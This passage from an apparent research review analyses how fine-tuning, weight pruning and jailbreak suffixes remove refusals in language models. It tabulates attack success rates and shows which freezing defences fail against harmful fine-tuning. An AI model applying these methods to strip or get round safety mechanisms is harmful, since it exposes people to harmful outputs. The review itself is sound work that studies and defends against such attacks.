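The wrapper account also fits two explanations of how fine-tuning attacks work. If safety training puts a wrapper around harmful capabilities, later fine-tuning might remove it. But harmful fine-tuning is also fine-tuning, so it might instead put a second wrapper around refusal and leave the safety mechanism working underneath, which would be very close to the alternative-pathway hypothesis. The counting experiments allow both explanations and do not favour either.

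### A change that acts on unsafe requests

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to refusal itself. The researchers built an artificial language in which each instruction combines a task with something to apply it to. Neither part is unsafe alone. For example, "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They taught small models to follow instructions, then used one of three safety training methods, including DPO, to train them to answer unsafe instructions with a null token, which stood in for a refusal.

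To see what had changed, the researchers subtracted one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W_safety − W_instruction.

In the late MLP layers examined, ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce. Unsafe inputs therefore picked up a component that safe inputs lacked, and the two kinds of input formed separate clusters in the model's activations.

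The researchers also varied the size of the adjustment by using weights of the form W_instruction + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 gives the model after it. Raising α pulled the two clusters further apart, and values above 1 made one of the weaker training methods more resistant to attack without harming performance on safe inputs. Because the researchers changed the weights directly instead of only observing them, these results are fairly strong evidence that ΔW produces the refusals.

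Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, succeeded in these models when their activations resembled those of safe inputs. ΔW then had little effect on them, and the models followed the instruction. These prompts went around an intact safety mechanism without changing the weights. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect if it changed earlier layers so that harmful requests no longer triggered ΔW. It could also shrink ΔW directly. The experiments don't show which happens, because Jain and colleagues attacked the models with inputs rather than further training.

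They found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B by comparing each base model with its released chat version. This comparison isolates the effects of safety training less well than the artificial one, because it includes everything Meta did in post-training, most of which had nothing to do with safety.

### Tests on larger models

If safety training adds only a thin layer to the base model, most of the model's internals should look the same afterwards. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. The prediction held for factual knowledge. They used activation patching to map where Llama stores facts, and the maps for the base and chat models had correlations of at least 0.98. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also carried over. A probe fitted to the base model classified the chat model's activations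 about as well as the chat model's own probe.

The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each of three models: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the finished chat model. They then tested each direction on the chat model. The table shows the share of the chat model's responses that opened with a refusal phrase.

| Direction applied to the chat model | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
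|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From the supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, and the researchers found similarly limited transfer in Gemma-2-9B and a small Qwen model. They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, which would make refusal more than a small adjustment to something the base model already had.

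One problem with this conclusion is that the direction extracted from the Llama base model may mostly represent the recognition of harm rather than refusal. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and removing the direction lowered that only to 17%. The transfer was also not always poor, since adding the base model's direction to the supervised version made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts.

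Du and colleagues, who also cite earlier work by Connor Kissane and others, report that a chat model's refusal direction works when transferred to its base model. The base model's later layers can therefore already turn a signal along this direction into a refusal. Post-training may mostly teach the model to produce the signal when a request is harmful. Refusal would then combine a new link, from recognising harm to producing the signal, with an ability the base model already had, and fine-tuning could defeat refusal by weakening that link.

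The effects also depend on the training method, so it is risky to generalise from DPO. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Most internal features survived under every method. But in two of the three models DPO rotated many of the shared features, and a linear probe was then worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. Another method, KTO, made the probe better at this. These differences barely showed in behaviour. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.33 before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO.

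All three models were already instruction-tuned, and the training data covered general preferences rather than safety, so the results can't show how refusal first develops. But they do show that models with similar behaviour can differ internally because developers trained them differently. Two chat models that refuse equally often may therefore lose their refusals in different ways.

The studies also disagree on where the changes are. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) traced preference-related behaviour mainly to the middle layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, though it used only 80 pairs of responses.

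### From safety training to later fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after safety training is a good way to see what the training leaves in place. In every case where researchers looked for an earlier capability, they found much of it intact, so an attack could reopen an old route to harmful text.

Studies of how safety training changes a model can't show whether an attack reverses those changes or bypasses them. An attack may also change the model in a different way from safety training. DPO keeps the model close to its original, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such constraint. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be why fine-tuning produced localised wrappers in one study while DPO produced a diffuse offset in theirs. If so, harmful fine-tuning could defeat a diffuse safety mechanism with a concentrated change.

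Comparing three models would be more informative than comparing two. Take the same harmful prompt and the same layer, and let δ be the change in the residual stream from safety training and ε the further change from harmful fine-tuning. The quantity

−(ε · δ) / (δ · δ)

is 1 if fine-tuning exactly reverses the safety offset and 0 if it moves the stream in an unrelated direction. A value near 1 would favour cancellation. A value near 0 would mean that the offset was still present and that something else had produced the compliance, which is what the alternative-pathway hypothesis predicts, although a general tendency to comply would give the same result.

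The measurement should start from a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training, like the one Jain and colleagues built in their artificial language. With a raw base model, δ would also include everything the model learned about being a chat assistant, and there is no reason to expect harmful fine-tuning to reverse that. Even with the right starting model, the measurement would only describe how the activations moved. To find out whether the reversal caused the model to comply, researchers would have to restore the lost part of the offset and see whether the model refused.

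## Experiments that freeze individual weights

If fine-tuning removes refusal by changing the weights that produce it, freezing those weights should preserve refusal. Researchers have tested this by scoring each weight for its importance to refusal, freezing the highest-scoring weights and fine-tuning the rest. Wei and colleagues found that refusal mostly disappeared even with two-thirds of the model frozen. Li and Kim (2024) report in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that freezing about 7% of a model's units protected refusal. The two studies used very different fine-tuning runs, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

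### Scoring weights by their importance to refusal

Wei and colleagues began with 420 harmful instructions and the refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat gave to them. For each example x, the loss L(x) is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the refusal. They scored every weight by

score(W_ij) = average over x of |W_ij × ∂L(x)/∂W_ij|,

where W_ij is the entry in row i and column j of a matrix, and ∂L(x)/∂W_ij is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that entry.

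Removing a weight means setting it to zero, which is a change of −W_ij, so the product of the weight and its gradient estimates how much the removal would change the loss. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.06, whereas a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.005. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the weight's current value and zero. It also scores each weight separately, so two weights that compensate for each other's removal can both get low scores even if removing the pair would stop the model from refusing.

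The researchers then calculated the same score on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, after filtering out anything related to safety. Within each row of each matrix, they took the top q% of weights for safety and struck out any that were also in the top p% for general ability, or "utility":

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p).

With p and q both set to 5, the list contained 2.41% of the weights, so about half of the weights that mattered most for refusal were also among those that mattered most for general ability.

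Wei and colleagues call the entries on these lists neurons, but each is a single weight in a matrix. A neuron in the usual sense, like those in GPT-2's MLP blocks, has a row of weights, often thousands.

When the researchers set the listed 2.41% of weights to zero, the attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts rose from 0 to 0.92, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to 0.51. In the 13-billion-parameter version, removing 1.72% raised the attack success rate to 0.96. Removing fewer weights had less effect on plain requests but left the model easy to manipulate with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to defeat refusal. With 0.66% of its weights removed, the larger model answered 30% of plain harmful requests and 82% when the researchers added suffixes that had not worked on the original model.

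Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler way of finding safety-critical parts. They trained a probe on each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, and about half of the probes were more than 95% accurate. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than removing the listed weights did, for the same loss of general ability. This is further evidence that a component can carry information about harm without doing much to produce refusals.

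### Freezing the highest-scoring weights

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples and varied the share of weights they froze. The table shows the attack success rate, which they scored by searching for refusal phrases.

| Fine-tuning examples | Nothing frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
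| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In this test the researchers froze the weights with the highest safety scores, without excluding those that also mattered for general ability. The percentages are evidence of this, because the matrices inside Llama-2-7B's layers hold about 96.1% of its parameters, and the five percentages frozen are exactly 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of that. The lists of weights whose removal abolished refusal came from the top 8% or less, so even the smallest freeze should have covered them, along with many of the shared weights that those lists leave out. The freeze may still have missed part of the safety mechanism, but that objection is weaker when 67% of the weights are frozen than when 3% are.

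The effect of the freeze depended heavily on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 67% of the weights frozen, 10 examples raised the attack success rate to 0.23, compared with 0.53 when nothing was frozen. With 50 examples, the rate under the freeze reached 0.85, well above that 0.53. The freeze therefore delayed the loss of refusal, but by fewer than 40 examples. At 100 examples, the difference between 0.94 and 0.89 is five prompts out of 100, which could easily be chance.

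It is unclear whether the delay depended on which weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues compared their method with random selection when they removed weights, but they did not report results for freezing a random set. Common optimisers move every trainable weight by a similar amount at each step. With a random 67% of the weights frozen, each early step would therefore have about a third of its usual effect on the loss, and 10 examples might do as much as three or four normally would. That alone could explain much of the drop from 0.53 to 0.23.

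Work on a different problem gives some idea of how much freezing random weights can achieve. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) taught Qwen3-1.7B facts about 150 invented entities and measured how well it kept its general abilities by its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. That accuracy was 0.577 before training, 0.263 after full fine-tuning and 0.356 when the attention weights were frozen. Also freezing a random 35% of the MLP weights raised it to 0.426. Choosing the 35% with Wanda, a scoring method that Wei and colleagues had also tried, raised it to 0.458, so random freezing gave more than two-thirds of Wanda's improvement over freezing attention alone. Another published scoring method did no better than random selection, but the best one reached 0.511. The model learned about 99% of the new facts in every case.

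Aguilar did not study refusal, where the proportions could differ. But the result shows why a freezing experiment needs a random control. If a random freeze of 67% had also lowered the attack success rate to 0.23, Wei and colleagues would have learned nothing from the scores about how fine-tuning defeats refusal. If the rate had stayed near 0.53, that would be good evidence that changes to the high-scoring weights normally contribute to the loss of refusal, at least at small doses. This would partly support damage over a pure bypass.

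This experiment is also questionable evidence for a new route from harmful requests to compliance, because the training data was harmless. In the toy model above, harmless examples can increase the general tendency to comply, but they can't train a route that only harmful requests activate. Real models don't separate the two so cleanly. Even so, the results that led to the alternative-pathway hypothesis fit an increased general tendency to comply at least as well as they fit a new route.

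### Why frozen weights can compute something new

The alternative-pathway hypothesis requires the old safety mechanism to keep working, and a freeze of individual weights doesn't ensure this. Output i of a weight matrix is

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j,

where the x_j are the inputs. Because Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row, every row kept some that could change. In a row of 4,096 weights, freezing the top 70% leaves about 1,229 trainable. Fine-tuning could therefore alter every output of every matrix inside the layers, including any that helped to produce refusals.

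Freezing whole rows would close that gap, but fine-tuning could still change the inputs to those rows. Suppose a frozen weight of 4 received an input of 1 for harmful requests before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the input drops to 0.1, the weight contributes 0.4 instead of 4. Someone who checked only the weight would conclude that the safety mechanism was intact, though it had almost stopped working.

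Aguilar tested how much this matters in a small image classifier, where it is possible to cut the connections through which trainable neurons change the inputs to frozen ones. The network first learned to recognise 20 kinds of object, then to read digits. With 70% of its neurons frozen and those connections cut, it kept 57% accuracy on the original task, compared with 33% after gentle fine-tuning with nothing frozen. Carefully choosing which neurons to freeze helped only when the connections were cut. When Aguilar left them in place, the chosen neurons did worse than randomly chosen ones.

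That cut is hard to make in a transformer because all its layers read from and write to the same residual stream. Freezing weights in the middle of the model therefore tests whether fine-tuning has to change those weights, but not whether they still serve the same function afterwards.

### Freezing whole neurons

Li and Kim propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. They call this the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, and they reason that such a simple two-way choice should depend on few components. They looked for these components among whole neurons and channels instead of single weights. Each unit's importance is

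score_j = variance of x_j × ‖w_j‖²,

where x_j is the unit's activation across a set of prompts and w_j is the vector of weights that carries it into the next part of the network. A unit scores highly if its activation varies a lot and its outgoing weights are large.

They calculated this score once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions, using the same kinds of data as Wei and colleagues. Units whose safety score most exceeds their general score are safety-critical, and those with the largest difference in the other direction are utility-critical. Units with low scores on both are redundant, and the rest are "complex" units that serve both purposes. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.3% of the units were safety-critical. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% without the model's system prompt and from 3% to 19% with it, while accuracy on general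 tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%.

Li and Kim then fine-tuned three models on harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. In one version they froze the safety-critical units plus the complex units most important for safety, about 7% of the total in Llama-2. In another they froze all the safety-critical and complex units. They trained the frozen versions for twice as many epochs as the unrestricted ones, so that the frozen versions fitted the new data at least as well. This makes it less likely that the frozen models stayed safer simply by learning less.

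The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, with a safety classifier as the judge.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Smaller freeze | Larger freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 2.4% | 17.9% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
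| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 45.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 80.3% |

"Preserves" is too strong a word for most of these results. In Llama-2, the smaller freeze prevented about 40% of the increase in harmful answers, and the larger one prevented between 49% and 66%. In Llama-3, the smaller freeze prevented only 11 to 15% of the increase, although Li and Kim had also frozen the model's first 12 layers to save computation. In Mistral, freezing prevented 29% of the increase for Alpaca and 9% for GSM8K. Li and Kim argue that no freeze could be expected to make up for Mistral's poor initial alignment. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the weak protection of Llama-3, which initially refused nearly as often as Llama-2.

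The larger freeze covers most of each model's units. By Li and Kim's counts, the safety-critical and complex units together make up about 72% of Llama-2's units, 87% of Llama-3's and 85% of Mistral's. Even with those units frozen, fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised Mistral's attack success rate from 45.5% to 80.3%.

Li and Kim report better results on AdvBench, the benchmark that Wei and colleagues used. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Dolly, for example, the smaller freeze lowered the attack success rate from 11.9% to 3.7%. But HEx-PHI is the fairer test, because they used 420 of AdvBench's 520 prompts to choose the units and then apparently tested on all 520. The rate they report before fine-tuning is 0.19%, which is one prompt in 520.

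### Did the choice of units matter?

Li and Kim compared their method with LoRA and two other techniques that train few parameters, to show that the protection came from freezing the right units and not just from updating fewer parameters. After training on Alpaca, GPT-4 gave its worst harmfulness rating to 25.2% of the LoRA model's answers, against 16.1% after full fine-tuning and 4.5% with the larger freeze. But LoRA is a poor control for freezing, because its correction BA can change every entry of the matrix it is added to, so it holds no unit in that matrix fixed. A random freeze of the same size would have been a much better comparison, but Li and Kim don't report one.

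Li and Kim's comparison with another method comes closer to a control. Zhao and others had proposed finding safety neurons by measuring how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is switched off. Li and Kim enlarged that selection to 6.3% of neurons, nearly the size of their own smaller frozen set, and fine-tuned Llama-2 with each set frozen. After training on Alpaca, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 12.4% with the Zhao selection and 12.1% with their own. After training on GSM8K, the rates were 12.4% and 11.5%. The gap on AdvBench was wider, at 4.4% against 3.0% after Alpaca, but Li and Kim had used AdvBench to choose their units. HEx-PHI is therefore the cleaner test, and on it two quite different selections gave nearly the same protection. Both selections were meant to pick out safety neurons, however, so a random selection might still have done worse.

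Li and Kim also trained Llama-2 on Dolly without freezing the safety-critical units. After training, more than 65% of these units had moved into another category, usually the one for complex units. Li and Kim conclude that fine-tuning repurposes safety-critical units for the new task. This is a version of the damage explanation, and if it is right, freezing works by preventing that change.

The evidence for a takeover is weaker than it looks in the figure. Li and Kim categorize units by ranking their scores, so a small change near a cut-off can move a unit into a different category. The scores also depend on how much a unit's activation varies, which depends on its inputs, so a unit could change category even if its own weights stay the same. This may partly explain why Li and Kim found that freezing reduced the movement between categories but did not end it.

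### Why the two freezing results differ

Li and Kim point out that the freeze tested by Wei and colleagues failed after training on only 50 Alpaca examples, whereas theirs held up on the whole dataset of about 52,000. They suggest that the neuron is the basic unit of safety. Freezing whole neurons may well protect a computation better than freezing scattered weights. The comparison doesn't establish this, though, because the two teams' results also differ widely in runs where no weights were frozen, and the choice of what to freeze can't explain that difference.

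Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca with nothing frozen, tested it on AdvBench and counted refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues found that 100 examples raised the attack success rate to 94%, while Li and Kim found that the whole dataset raised it to only 5.3%. Since more of the same data did far less harm, the difference must come from something else in the training or testing set-up, such as the learning rate, batch size or prompt format. Fraser and colleagues found that small changes of this kind can greatly change safety scores.

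Li and Kim's freeze therefore had much less to protect against. Wei and colleagues' freeze also worked fairly well when fine-tuning was mild, cutting the attack success rate from 53% to 23% after training on 10 examples. That is about the same relative reduction as Li and Kim achieved on HEx-PHI, from 18.4% to 7.9%, with a freeze of similar size. Li and Kim's smaller freeze prevented only about 15% of the increase in the HEx-PHI rate in Llama-3 trained on Dolly, the case where fine-tuning raised that rate the most. The two sets of results are compatible if freezing removes some of the causes of lost refusal, which is enough under light fine-tuning but not under heavier fine-tuning. Li and Kim did not compare their method with the earlier one. Showing that freezing whole neurons explains the difference would require running both kinds of freeze on the same model with the same training settings.

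Neither team fine-tuned on harmful examples, although both describe their fine-tuning runs as attacks. Their results apply most directly to a customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary purposes and accidentally weakens its refusals. Someone who wants to remove refusals can use harmful data, train longer or raise the learning rate. The strongest freeze that Wei and colleagues tried failed after fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples, so there is little reason to expect it to stop an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and trains with it in mind.

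### Stitching in a second set of weights

Poppi and colleagues did use harmful data, and they describe their experiment as the first concrete evidence for alternative pathways, both in the 2024 version of their paper and in the one published in 2025. They mainly studied how the effects of fine-tuning carry over between languages. They found that fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples in one language also removed refusals in others, and they suspected that the same weights were responsible in every language.

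Poppi and colleagues' score for each weight closely resembles the one that Wei and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues' score estimates the effect of moving a weight from its current value to zero, while this one estimates the effect of moving it from its original value to its fine-tuned value. Poppi and colleagues also calculated the gradient on harmful answers instead of refusals. Their score therefore identifies the weights through which fine-tuning made the model comply, which may not be the weights that made it refuse.

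They calculated the score separately with harmful examples in each of five languages and kept only the weights that ranked in the top 20% for all five. For the Qwen-2 model fine-tuned in English, these made up 45.8% of each language's top 20%, or about 9% of the model's weights. They then copied these weights into the original model.

Next they returned to the original model, froze the selected weights and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. They scored the weights again, selected a second set and stitched that into the original model as well.

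The table shows violation rates for Qwen-2 on 315 harmful prompts translated into several languages. A response counts as a violation only if two judge models both classify it as harmful.

| Version of Qwen-2 | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Fully fine-tuned, nothing frozen | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
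| First set stitched in | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Second set stitched in, after the freeze | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

Weights outside the first set can make the original model comply with many harmful requests. In English, this second set was about as effective as the first, and each produced roughly 60% as many violations as full fine-tuning. This is a problem for any defence that protects only the first set. The result also goes beyond what Wei and colleagues showed, because stitching directly tests whether the other weights are enough to cause compliance.

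The comparison between the two sets is uneven because the second must have been more than twice as large as the first. Poppi and colleagues kept the same 20% cut-off, but the share of each language's list that was common to all the lists rose from 45.8% before the freeze to 99.9% after it. The second set would therefore have contained about 20% of the model's weights, and it was considerably less effective per weight. Under the freeze, fine-tuning may have taken a poorer substitute for its usual route, which would suggest that the frozen weights normally do play a part.

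Poppi and colleagues explain the near-perfect overlap by saying that few weights with safety-related information were left after the freeze. A more mundane possibility is that fewer than 20% of the weights moved at all. Every language's list would then have to include every weight that moved, so the lists would be almost identical whatever those weights did. Poppi and colleagues don't report how many weights moved, which would settle this.

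The paper also doesn't report the complete model's violation rate after fine-tuning under the freeze. It gives a rate only for the original model with the second set of weights stitched in. A rate of about 50% for the complete model, like that of the unrestricted one, would mean the freeze achieved nothing, while a rate of only 35% would mean it offered some protection. The experiment therefore shows that a second set of weights can produce harmful compliance, but not how much harder the freeze made the attack.

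### What would show that the old mechanism still works

Poppi and colleagues base their argument on two facts: the second set succeeded, and it shares no weights with the first. As explained above, the lack of overlap was certain in advance, and the stitching result shows only that changing other weights is sufficient, not that the original safety mechanism still runs in the stitched model.

Every weight in the first set has its original value in that model, but the set may still behave differently if its inputs change. The second set is spread through the same network, and some of it may lie in earlier layers. Changes to those weights could weaken the signal that marks a request as harmful, and the first set would then fail to contribute to a refusal. This upstream damage would produce the same violation rates as a bypass.

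The missing control is to restore the frozen weights' inputs as well as their values. For each harmful prompt, researchers could run the original model and record its inputs, x_j^original, to every frozen weight. They could then run the model that had been fine-tuned under the freeze and change only the part of each output that comes from the frozen weights, so that

Σ_(j frozen) W_ij x_j becomes Σ_(j frozen) W_ij x_j^original.

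The frozen weights would then contribute exactly what they did before fine-tuning. If the model refused again, fine-tuning must have defeated refusal at least partly by cutting off the mechanism's inputs. If it still complied, and the frozen weights had been contributing normally even without the intervention, then the new weights were overriding a mechanism that still worked. Testing refusals unrelated to harm would help show whether the new weights did this through a specific new route or a general tendency to comply.

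This test is informative only with a small set of weights. Restoring the contribution of 67% of a model would recreate most of the original computation and bring refusal back almost automatically, for the same reason that patching the last layer does. The 1.3% of units that Li and Kim call safety-critical, or one of the lists of under 3% from Wei and colleagues, would be better choices. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with a random set of the same size, because if that brought back just as much refusal, the result would not be evidence about the safety mechanism in particular.

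Freezing every layer from the bottom of the model up to some depth keeps the inputs to the frozen layers fixed without any patching. Nothing trainable comes before these layers, so on any given text they compute exactly what they did before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues used this design in their 2026 experiments and, as a control, froze the same number of layers elsewhere in the model.

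## Experiments that freeze whole layers

Freezing whole layers avoids a weakness of the freezes that Wei and colleagues tried, which left trainable weights scattered among the frozen ones. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed this defence in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They identified a small group of adjacent middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and reported that freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved much of a model's safety. In a harder test, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had identified, and in other runs half or more of each model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still removed nearly all explicit refusals.

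### Finding the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues worked with four chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on the paper outline the procedure. The researchers first ran pairs of requests through each model and compared the two residual-stream vectors at every layer by cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers, a clear gap opened between pairs of two normal requests and pairs of one normal and one malicious request. The base models did not show this gap, so the researchers attributed it to safety training. They could not check Phi-3-mini, because its makers had not released a base version.

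The missing gap can be reconciled with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose probes separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well in base models as in safety-trained ones. Cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, while a probe can pick out one direction. Suppose a base model represents a normal request as (10, 0.5) and a malicious one as (10, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.995, but the second number separates them perfectly. If safety training changes the vectors to (10, 3) and (10, −3), the similarity falls to 0.835 and a gap appears, although a probe separates them no better than before. The safety layers may therefore amplify a distinction the model could already make.

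To find the edges of the band, Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and measured over-rejection, which means refusing harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. With a constant above 1, they extended the range one layer at a time. Adding a layer that mattered for safety increased over-rejection, and adding one that didn't weakened the effect. The final bands were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, counting from 0. Gemma has 18 layers and the others have 32.

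This search reveals little about the layers outside the band. *SLDR* (2026), which describes a later defence, notes that the criteria used in such work do not explicitly show whether a layer increases or decreases refusal. It adds a signed measure that distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from those that decrease it. Fine-tuning could strengthen a layer of the second kind and so weaken refusal without changing the safety layers.

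### The defence and its retest

Li, Yao and colleagues propose a defence called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the safety layers and trains the rest of the model. They report that it preserved safety significantly better than full fine-tuning and took less computation, while the models learned their new tasks about as well. According to Baek's slides, the evidence is weaker because the researchers tested few models and used a private dataset of only 721 items.

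Accounts of the training data differ. Lee and colleagues say the published evaluation used ordinary instruction data or backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Baek also lists harmful data and a kind called an implicit attack. Such uncertainty is common in the field. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) counted more than twenty methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning that had appeared within a year, including SPPFT, and noted that researchers tended to evaluate each one under its own settings.

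Lee and colleagues repeated the freeze with the four published bands of layers. They used full fine-tuning, as in the original work, but trained on 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. They also ran a matched freeze of an equally wide band higher in the network. The table shows the percentage of harmful test prompts that each model refused, with the range over three training runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Matched freeze |
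|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

Freezing the safety layers gave almost no protection here and had no clear advantage over freezing other layers. The results were best on Gemma, but in one of its three runs the matched freeze preserved more refusal than SPPFT. These results don't contradict the earlier ones on ordinary data, which should weaken refusal much less. But they show that the defence fails against someone who deliberately trains on harmful examples.

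Freezing layers in the middle of the network leaves the same gap that Aguilar found with frozen neurons. None of the four frozen bands includes the first six layers, so fine-tuning can still change the input to the safety layers.

To measure the effect of changing those early layers alone, Lee and colleagues restricted harmful fine-tuning to the first four layers of the six chat models from their main experiments. Refusal rates fell to between 0 and 32%, and a judge model rated 50 to 95% of the responses unsafe. The middle layers all kept their original weights, so an attack like this may disable the safety mechanism by changing its inputs, rather than bypass it.

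### Measuring the transition depth

Freezing every layer from the bottom up to some boundary closes this gap, but researchers have to choose the boundary. Lee and colleagues chose it by activation patching. They used six models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (which shares Llama's base model), OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They left out a seventh, Mistral-7B, because it refused only 16 to 18% of harmful prompts to begin with. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples and ran every combination three times.

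They then patched the original model's full state at one layer into the fine-tuned model, at every token of the prompt and reply. The transition depth is the shallowest measured layer at which this restores at least half of the refusal that patching can restore. Most of the increase in refusal happened over a few layers. In one set of Llama runs with 100 examples, refusal was 0–5% after patching at layer 12, 77–91% at layer 15 and 90–93% at layer 18.

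This kind of patch is equivalent to stitching. Once the original state replaces everything at layer 15, the fine-tuned layers below no longer affect the answer, so the result is the same as running the original model's layers 0 to 15 followed by the fine-tuned layers 16 to 31. In the Llama runs, therefore, the changes above layer 12 were enough to abolish refusal, but the changes above layer 15 were not. The changes in layers 13 to 15 were therefore important in these runs, though they may not have been enough on their own.

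Lee and colleagues also tested whether the patched state had to come from the same request. In Llama's middle layers, a state from a different harmful request restored refusal on roughly half the prompts, compared with at least 90% for a state from the same request. At layer 27, the two worked about equally well. The state in the middle layers seems to depend partly on what the request is about, while the state near the top seems closer to a general instruction to refuse.

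The transition moved deeper as the number of fine-tuning examples increased. In Llama it averaged about layer 12 after 5 examples and layer 17 after 100, and in all six models it was deeper at 100 examples than at the smallest number that removed refusal. On average, it did not move between 50 and 100. The measurements are coarse because the researchers patched only eight layers per model in this sweep, three to five layers apart. They also treated the four model families as the independent cases, so even if all four agree, the one-sided p-value can't be below (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625.

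### Freezing every layer up to the transition

If the transition marks the part of the network that an attack must change, freezing the layers up to it should preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues froze each model up to its transition depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning on the layers above. For the matched freeze, they instead froze the same number of layers, counting down from the top. The table shows percentages after training on 100 examples. Before this training, the models refused 91 to 100% of the prompts, and the judge rated 0 to 9% of their responses unsafe.

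| Model | Layers frozen | Refused, freeze | Refused, matched freeze | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1 | 0 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3 | 1–4 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2 | 6–7 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
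| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0 | 2–7 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

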